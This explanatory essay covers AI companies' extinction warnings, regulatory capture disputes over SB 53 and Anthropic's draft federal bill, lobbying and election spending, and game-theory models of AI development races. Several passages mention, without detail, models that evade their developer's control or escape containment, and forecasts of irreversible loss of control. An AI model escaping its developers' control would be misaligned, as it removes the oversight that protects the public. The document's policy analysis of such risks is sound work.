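To judge whether warnings are advertising, it is more useful to look at how executives speak to large audiences than at whether the warnings backfired, since a badly planned campaign can backfire too. Someone using extinction as advertising should emphasize it on television. Coxon said that executives do the reverse. In his resignation thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their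 language in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2026), gave the example of a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he sincerely believed that AI could kill all humans, and Amodei turned to whether Coxon's criticism had been aimed mainly at Anthropic. Coxon and Soares both want the public to be more alarmed, so they may be quick to notice evasions. Still, what they describe fits a company that gains from seeming responsible and from having a powerful product, but also has to sell shares to investors who could be alarmed by a warning that AI might kill them.

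### The MisAnthropic Statement

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think it should warn more about AI and build less of it. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself beyond human control "yet races to build it first". They say the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center also called the attempt to build such AI reckless.

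The same organization published the 2023 extinction statement, which Calo had described as good marketing for the industry. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, and many of the new statement's signatories accept that the danger is real. One signatory, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in TIME that he believes there is about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). People like Irving think the misleading part of the advertisement is the suggestion that Anthropic is the safe choice.

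The center backed this up with three complaints, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). One is that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and another concerns its lobbying on safety bills. The third, which bears directly on advertising, is that Anthropic describes self-improving AI to the public as a grave danger and to investors as a core advantage.

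The two messages don't strictly contradict each other, because a technology can be both dangerous to humanity and profitable for its owner. Anthropic's leaders have long argued that if someone is going to build it, a careful company should be in front. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that is moral, but he argues that anyone who does build it has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a company that warned of the danger and then carried on as before would be doing worse than one that stayed silent, because it would gain trust it hadn't earned.

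The signatories agree on little else. They include the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause and also Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some of them would benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered. Igor Babuschkin co-founded its competitor xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business is built around open models. Most signatories are professors and campaigners with no such stake, so rivalry can't explain the coalition. But if commercial interests are a reason to suspect a company's warnings, they are also a reason to suspect a competitor's signature.

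### Skeptics have interests too

People who dismiss the danger often have more obvious interests than those who warn about it. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and rules that slowed AI would threaten the kind of investment his profession depends on. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, but he runs a $3 billion AI company. AI investment has been a major driver of recent American growth, which gives any administration a reason to play down talk of slowing AI. Trump has also struck deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success.

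LeCun dismissed fears of superintelligence for years before he started his company, so the company is unlikely to have caused his opinion. If old statements show that Amodei is sincere, they show that LeCun is too, and one of them is badly wrong despite being sincere.

Risk campaigners also have an interest in donations and influence, and academics who study bias or surveillance compete for grants with those who study extinction. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave hardly anyone to listen to. It would also confuse whether a person has a reason to make a claim with whether the claim is true. An electrician who profits from rewiring houses may be right that a house needs rewiring, though the profit is a reason to get a second opinion before paying.

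### How much is an interested warning worth?

Bayes' rule shows how much a motive should weaken a warning. Let D mean that the danger is real and W that a particular source gives a warning. Then

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × (1 − P(D))]

where:

- P(D) is the listener's belief in the danger before hearing the warning.
- P(W | D) is the chance that the source would warn if the danger were real.
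- P(W | not D) is the chance that the source would warn anyway if it were not.
- P(D | W) is the listener's belief afterwards.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and a company that profits from warnings would give one 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. The company's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 percent. If a disinterested source would also warn 90 percent of the time when the danger was real, but only 10 percent of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 percent.

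The same method works for denials. The table also includes an investor who profits from speed and would deny the danger 90 percent of the time if it were not real, and 60 percent of the time even if it were.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested source warns | 90% | 10% | 50% |
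| A company that profits from warnings warns | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| An investor who profits from speed denies the danger | 60% | 90% | 7% |
| The same investor warns | 40% | 10% | 31% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A warning that serves a company's interests is still some evidence of danger, as long as the company would warn more often when the danger is real. A self-interested denial is about equally weak evidence of safety, and a listener who heard both would end up back at exactly 10 percent. A warning against the speaker's own interests is much stronger evidence, which is why Coxon's resignation was better evidence than his former employer's essays.

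The formula also complicates Alexander's second argument, because a long record of warnings is good evidence of honesty but makes each new warning less informative. Someone who has been certain of the danger since 2013 would probably warn about it in 2026 whatever had happened in between. If the chance of a warning is 95 percent either way, the listener's belief stays at 10 percent. Listeners can learn more from people whose views have shifted. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who once worked on safety with Amodei, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

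Karpf's point about shared communities also means that the surveys and resignations are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though surely stronger than a single warning. If one warning from a disinterested source raised a listener's belief from 10 to 50 percent, a second, independent warning would raise it to 90. If the second source were only repeating the first, the listener's belief would stay at 50.

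All of this applies only when the listener has to take someone's word for it. If Anthropic says a model can break into a bank and an outside tester watches it break into a copy of the bank's system, Anthropic's motives no longer matter much. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already evaluates some companies' models, and OpenAI says it wants independent auditors if the government won't regulate. Such tests can check what a model can do now. They are less useful for checking a forecast that some future model will escape human control, so the listener still has to decide whom to trust about that.

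## Are the rules that companies ask for meant to shut out rivals?

A company can sincerely fear its own product and still ask for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. In August 2026, David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of asking for such rules and called it "regulatory capture". As Fortune (2026) summarized the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict regulation that only it can easily comply with, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

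Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use "regulatory capture" for any case in which an industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. A company can do this by pushing for strict rules that keep rivals out, as Sacks alleged, or for weak rules that leave it largely unconstrained. The conduct of AI companies since 2024 gives more reason to worry about weak rules than about strict ones.

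### How rules can protect the companies they regulate

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often want regulation and tend to get the kind they want. A favorable rule can be worth millions to each company, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. One of the main things companies seek from regulation is control over the entry of new competitors.

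Capture can also weaken existing rules. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated. It had also rubber-stamped inspection reports. This lax oversight made drilling more dangerous but didn't keep anyone out of the oil business.

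Strict rules keep competitors out mainly when every company pays about the same amount to comply. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year for an outside evaluation, security staff and lawyers. The figures are invented, except the largest developer's budget, which is about twice Anthropic's operating expenses for the first half of 2026. The last column assumes that the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that only the start-up earns less than that.

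| Developer | Annual budget | Share of budget if the rule covers everyone | Share of budget with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| Mid-sized developer | $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Largest developer | $34 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Without the exemption, the rule takes nearly 700 times as large a share of the start-up's budget as of the largest developer's. A fee of 0.1 percent of budget would take the same share from both, or $50,000 from the start-up and $34 million from the largest developer.

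Even so, $5 million would do little to stop anyone from building a frontier model. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every two and a half hours in early 2026, so a newcomer with enough money for the chips could also pay the lawyers. The cost matters more to companies that build smaller models, which are also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

A license can be a bigger obstacle because approval takes time. If it takes three months, a start-up with an annual budget of $50 million and nothing to sell spends $12.5 million while it waits. An established company can keep selling its previous model.

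Established companies also tend to help write the tests, since they know the technology best. They may propose tests based on what they already do. For instance, a test might require a filter on every query, which is easy for a company that runs its model on its own computers and impossible for one that lets people download the model.

Companies can ask for rules that shut out rivals without acting in bad faith. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described what he called "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support a law that also made the bootleggers richer. The theory explains how a rule wins support, but a rule may still be a good one even if some of its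 supporters profit from it.

### From licenses to open models

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. That summer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. According to Fortune (2023), he thought that people with legitimate worries about AI were lending cover to bad-faith actors who wanted rules that favored themselves. He made the argument on a podcast sponsored by his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups.

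The analogy also applies to Andreessen's own side, the campaign against regulation. Its Baptists are academics who need open-weight models for their research, and its bootleggers are investors in companies that build on those models.

By 2025 a16z was directing the charge at particular companies. *David Sacks* (a16z, 2025), the summary of a podcast with Sacks, promised to expose a "regulatory capture playbook" that "certain AI companies" were pushing. By 2026 the firm's main worry was for open models. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed a growing push to restrict them and what would happen if a handful of frontier developers came to dominate AI.

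*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a game-theory paper on AI races, cites Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow as critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Doctorow wants something very different from Horowitz, though. On his blog, he objects to economists who treat regulatory capture as inevitable and use it to argue for abolishing all regulation (Pluralistic, 2025). He would rather stop companies from growing powerful enough to capture a regulator.

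Doctorow also doubts the danger itself. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, he calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He complains there that large companies already defy regulation, not that safety rules would shut out start-ups. He wants public, open and auditable technology to replace the large companies' technology. Horowitz would presumably welcome the openness but not the limits on corporate power.

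In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. People can therefore fear regulatory capture and still want strict rules, as long as the companies don't write them.

### What the companies asked for in California

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

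Companies fought the leading bill on strict safety rules, which suggests they didn't want such rules. But their opposition is weaker evidence against Sacks's charge than it seems, because the bill exempted almost every start-up and so offered large companies little protection from small ones.

In a letter about the bill, Anthropic proposed that it focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". California would have held companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance what they had to do to prevent them. After lawmakers amended the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic's proposal would have loosened the rules for every developer the bill covered, which is the opposite of what Sacks describes.

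SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. A company trying to keep small rivals out would have wanted the bill to cover them.

In the same endorsement, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. This gives critics a better argument, because a law that requires a published safety policy adds little work for a company that already has one and more for a rival that has to write one. However, a rival with $500 million in revenue can afford that work.

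OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European agreements they had already joined. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs warned that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. The exemptions make that warning hard to believe, except as a prediction that later laws would reach further.

Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that other parties had limited the bill's strength. Outsiders can't easily check what a company asked for in private negotiations, but Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill when most of the industry preferred no state law at all.

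### Replacing state laws with federal ones

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Congress then considered a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the freeze and asked for federal transparency rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal (Quartz, 2026).

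Federal preemption of state AI laws would not clearly shut out rivals. Every additional state law adds a fixed cost, because companies of any size have to work out how to comply. A start-up therefore has more to gain from a single national rulebook than Google does. But if Congress overrides state laws on frontier models and puts little in their place, most of the benefit goes to the few large developers those laws cover.

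### Lobbying and election money

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic almost tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI almost doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

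The $3.53 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships over the same six months. The figures are also weak evidence of whether a company wants stricter or looser rules, because lobbyists have to disclose the subjects they work on but not which side they take. Those subjects include data centers and chip exports as well as safety.

Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors' aims differed. Leading the Future, the largest network of political action committees, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI's investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes committees backed by OpenAI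 and Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that supports regulation.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost, and Leading the Future then became more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, though its network had reported $34 million in cash.

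Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by the AI committees lost in November. Candidates lose for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that voters were punishing the industry.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that established AI companies want safety rules as a barrier to rivals. OpenAI is as established as Anthropic, so any such barrier would protect it too, but people with large stakes in it paid to defeat regulation. Sacks could reply that Anthropic expects to comply more cheaply than OpenAI, which is possible because Anthropic has staked more of its reputation on safety. But then Anthropic's main target would be another company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and start-ups would have much less to fear.

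Many critics of the industry worry mostly about weak rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogs ways in which AI companies and governments undermine regulation. The most common involve shaping how people talk about AI, and breaking or stretching laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor. The companies' most frequent justifications are that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it harms the national interest. These are arguments against regulation, so they would do little to help a company win strict rules that keep rivals out.

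### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the draft put its June proposals into legislative language. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

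Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The obvious comparison was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Obernolte, a Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed after learning what Mythos could do to computer systems, according to the legal research group LawAI. Anthropic's draft was much weaker, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued on several grounds:

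- **Evaluators.** They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. It would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.
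- **State laws.** The bill would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

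The draft also fell short of what Anthropic's chief executive had proposed. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory outside testing of those above a threshold of computing power. If private organizations did the testing, the government would authorize and inspect them, and they would have to follow set standards. The draft left out those standards. Its strict limits on the government's power to block a model were closer to the essay, in which Amodei had also asked for protection against political favoritism.

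Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said the company would revise the language on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said the thresholds borrowed from California probably needed another look. He defended a meaningful test in court because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. But he said the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power, which he compared to emergency action against workplace or chemical hazards.

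Mowshowitz thought this comparison supported the critics. A workplace accident is bad but limited, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. Workplace safety law also lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer beforehand. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

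Sacks's charge doesn't apply to this bill. Cheap, self-certified evaluators would make it easier for new companies to enter the market, and a strict standard for when a model can be blocked would protect their models too. The bill is consistent with the other kind of capture, in which a company asks for rules too weak to restrain it.

One provision might still favor large companies. If a court has to weigh how blocking a model would harm its users, a model that millions of people rely on will be harder to block than one that launched last week, even if both are equally dangerous.

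Anthropic also had reason to fear the government after the suspension of Fable 5 and the dispute with the Pentagon. A company with that experience might want judges to supervise the Commerce Department even if it cared only about safety. But that fear doesn't explain why evaluators should be able to certify themselves, because self-certification doesn't protect a company from a vindictive official.

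The politics have since moved toward stricter rules. By early December, a revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

### Should companies be allowed to slow down together?

Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk joined Altman in supporting Amodei's call for pacing. A private agreement between their companies to slow development could look like a cartel and could break American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and refused to accept public safety as a justification.

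By October, according to Gold's headline, AI developers were discussing antitrust in Washington. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and it has made limited exceptions before. A 1984 act reduced the damages companies face over joint research if they notify the government. The Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defense for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government has approved.

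The danger is that a safety agreement can also be very profitable. Suppose three developers each spend $4 billion a year on training new models and agree to train half as many. Each saves $2 billion, and none has to cut prices to compete with a rival's latest release. Customers would wait longer for new models and pay more. The public might still be better off if the companies spent the extra time on safety research, but the companies would profit even if they didn't.

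The scope of an antitrust exemption should depend on what the companies need to do together. Sharing a method for detecting biological weapons research barely restrains trade and carries little legal risk, but agreeing on when to pause training is much riskier. A narrow exemption could cover pauses tied to published test results, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. It could also let government officials attend the meetings.

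Some cooperation might need no agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can sometimes hold back because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. This is harder when they can't see each other's unreleased AI systems. An outside evaluator that published every developer's progress would help, without the companies having to exchange secrets directly.

A legal rule that limits all competing developers avoids the antitrust problem because each company is obeying the government. Companies can also generally lobby for such a rule together without breaking antitrust law, even if it would hurt their competitors, so it is especially important to examine what the rule contains.

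### Which provisions would keep newcomers out?

Some safety provisions give established companies an advantage, and others mostly burden the companies that ask for them.

| Provision | Whom it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| License required before release | Established companies | They can sell older models while they wait |
| Limits on open-weight models | Developers of closed models | They lose nothing, and start-ups lose a cheap starting point |
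| Tests based on the leaders' current methods | Established companies | They already know how to pass |
| Duties only above a revenue threshold | Newcomers | Small companies are exempt |
| Duties only above a fixed threshold of computing power | Newcomers at first | More companies cross it as chips get cheaper |
| Government-funded evaluations | Newcomers | They avoid a cost that larger rivals could easily pay |

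A computing-power threshold matches the danger better than a revenue threshold, since a company with no sales can still train a powerful model. But a threshold that only a few developers reach today could cover hundreds in several years, so legislators would have to raise it as ordinary models became more powerful. SB 53 uses computing power to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties.

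Sacks and Horowitz's case is strongest when it comes to limits on open-weight models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that open models are cheap to use and easy to modify, so start-ups and researchers will build much of their work on them. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which has money at stake, but they are surely right about the cost.

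A rule could restrict models with published parameters without mentioning them. Amodei wrote in his June essay that the government should be able to reverse the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic could comply by switching its model off, but a developer that had published its model's parameters couldn't, because people would already have copies. Such a rule would benefit Anthropic commercially, but it would also respond to a real danger, since a model that can't be recalled is harder to make safe after someone finds a flaw. The rule would do both whatever Amodei's motives were, so his support for it doesn't show whether he wants to shut out rivals.

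## Why do rival developers go faster than they would jointly choose?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would also pause. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

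If both men meant what they said, their companies were developing AI faster than either man would choose if he could set the pace for everyone. Developers can race like this without being reckless or doubting the danger. Several economic models explain how, but they differ on whether better information and better safety research would slow a race.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

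The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. Unlike disinterested scientists, teams also mind losing, and their "enmity", e, measures how much. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Each team wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

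s = μ/(en)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 percent. If they all chose total safety instead, each would win just as often and there would be no disaster. But any team that expected the others to do so could improve its odds by cutting its own precautions slightly.

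Information usually makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three settings.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Disaster if no team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
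| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, because strong teams expect to win without taking them.

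There are exceptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, making all capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. When skill matters a lot (μ = 4) and teams know only their own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, as would building trust between them.

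Crowding also affects whether companies stay in the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that beyond a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose, on average, from reaching artificial general intelligence. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

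The critical number also matters for policy. Giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but in an industry with few companies it also makes the arrival safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions. Limiting access to chips could therefore make the arrival less safe in such an industry.

In both models, developers race by skimping on precautions, but skimping may now save very little time. By the earlier estimate, a company that abolished all its dedicated safety research would finish an 18-month takeoff period only about 16 days sooner. That suggests a fairly large μ, although the saving is small partly because the company was assumed to spend so little on safety in the first place. Capabilities can also outrun safety research without any company cutting its safety budget, because the companies move too fast.

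### When both companies would gain by slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh study this second problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two companies each advance their capabilities at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits arrives at some hazard rate, which may rise with the distance above the threshold.

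A company's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. If both companies advance at the same pace, their profits grow at rate α − β.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ per year everywhere above the threshold. In this example, the companies discount future profits at r = 0.15 a year, with α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5. They start at the threshold, each earning 1 unit a year.

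If both companies pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, profits grow by 0.5 × 0.10 = 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster. Each company is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster occurs, and each company is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), where λ is the hazard rate of disaster. Each is worth 12.5 if λ is 0.03, so both prefer racing, but only 7.7 if λ is 0.08, when both would be better off pacing.

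These values are for futures in which both companies do the same thing. To predict what the companies will do, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither company can do better by changing only its own. Permanent pacing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here. Permanent racing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Calculating this second limit requires a value for α itself, not just for α − β. If α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, the limit is 0.10.

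| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 8 percent a year, the companies can get stuck in a race that both would like to leave. If the leader slows down for a year, it gives up half a unit of capability, which lowers its later profits by about 10 percent if its rival keeps racing. In return, it avoids at best the 8 percent hazard. If the rival slows down too, the loss is only about 5 percent, because each company benefits from the other's slower progress. Each will slow down if it expects the other to do the same, and race otherwise.

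If the companies wait too long, a joint pause can become worse for them than racing. Once both are above the threshold, slowing down together has to start with a pause until safety catches up, and their existing models stay dangerous in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.08, pausing together beats racing only if safety catches up within about 2.3 years.

In the model, faster safety progress favors pacing over racing, because a company gives up less growth by staying below the threshold when the threshold rises faster. If safety advances at g = 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.02 and 0.04. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08, and pacing becomes possible even at 0.03.

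All this assumes that the companies know the hazard and agree on it. A company that estimated the hazard at 0.03 could do better by racing than by pacing permanently, whatever its rival did. One such company would be enough to prevent a lasting slowdown, even if every other company correctly estimated the hazard at 0.08.

### Does it help to see what rivals are doing?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing also depends on companies detecting secret racing soon enough for the threat of retaliation to deter it. If a rival's progress becomes visible only when it releases an AI model, after a lag of L years, a company that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond, and it keeps that lead.

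The lag must be shorter when the hazard is lower. With the numbers above, pacing could continue despite a lag of up to about eight years at a hazard of 0.08, about two years at 0.06, and about five months at 0.052. A hidden model would therefore do the most damage to an agreement when the hazard was barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two companies in which a company that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, because a company that stops at that limit knows its rival will stop too. If the news takes long enough to arrive, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Neither company wants to stop first because it would fall behind while the danger continued.

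Faster news can also do harm. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that suspect their rival might never stop under any circumstances:

- If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may either stop at once or race forever.
- If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate detection speeds, faster detection can mean that a company would lose little by waiting for its rival to stop first. If both companies wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

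In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that information mostly increased the danger, which seems to contradict the case for openness. The difference comes from when companies get information and what they can do with it. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others afterwards. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to choose a lower level. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies watch each other over time, so one can slow down on the condition that the other does.

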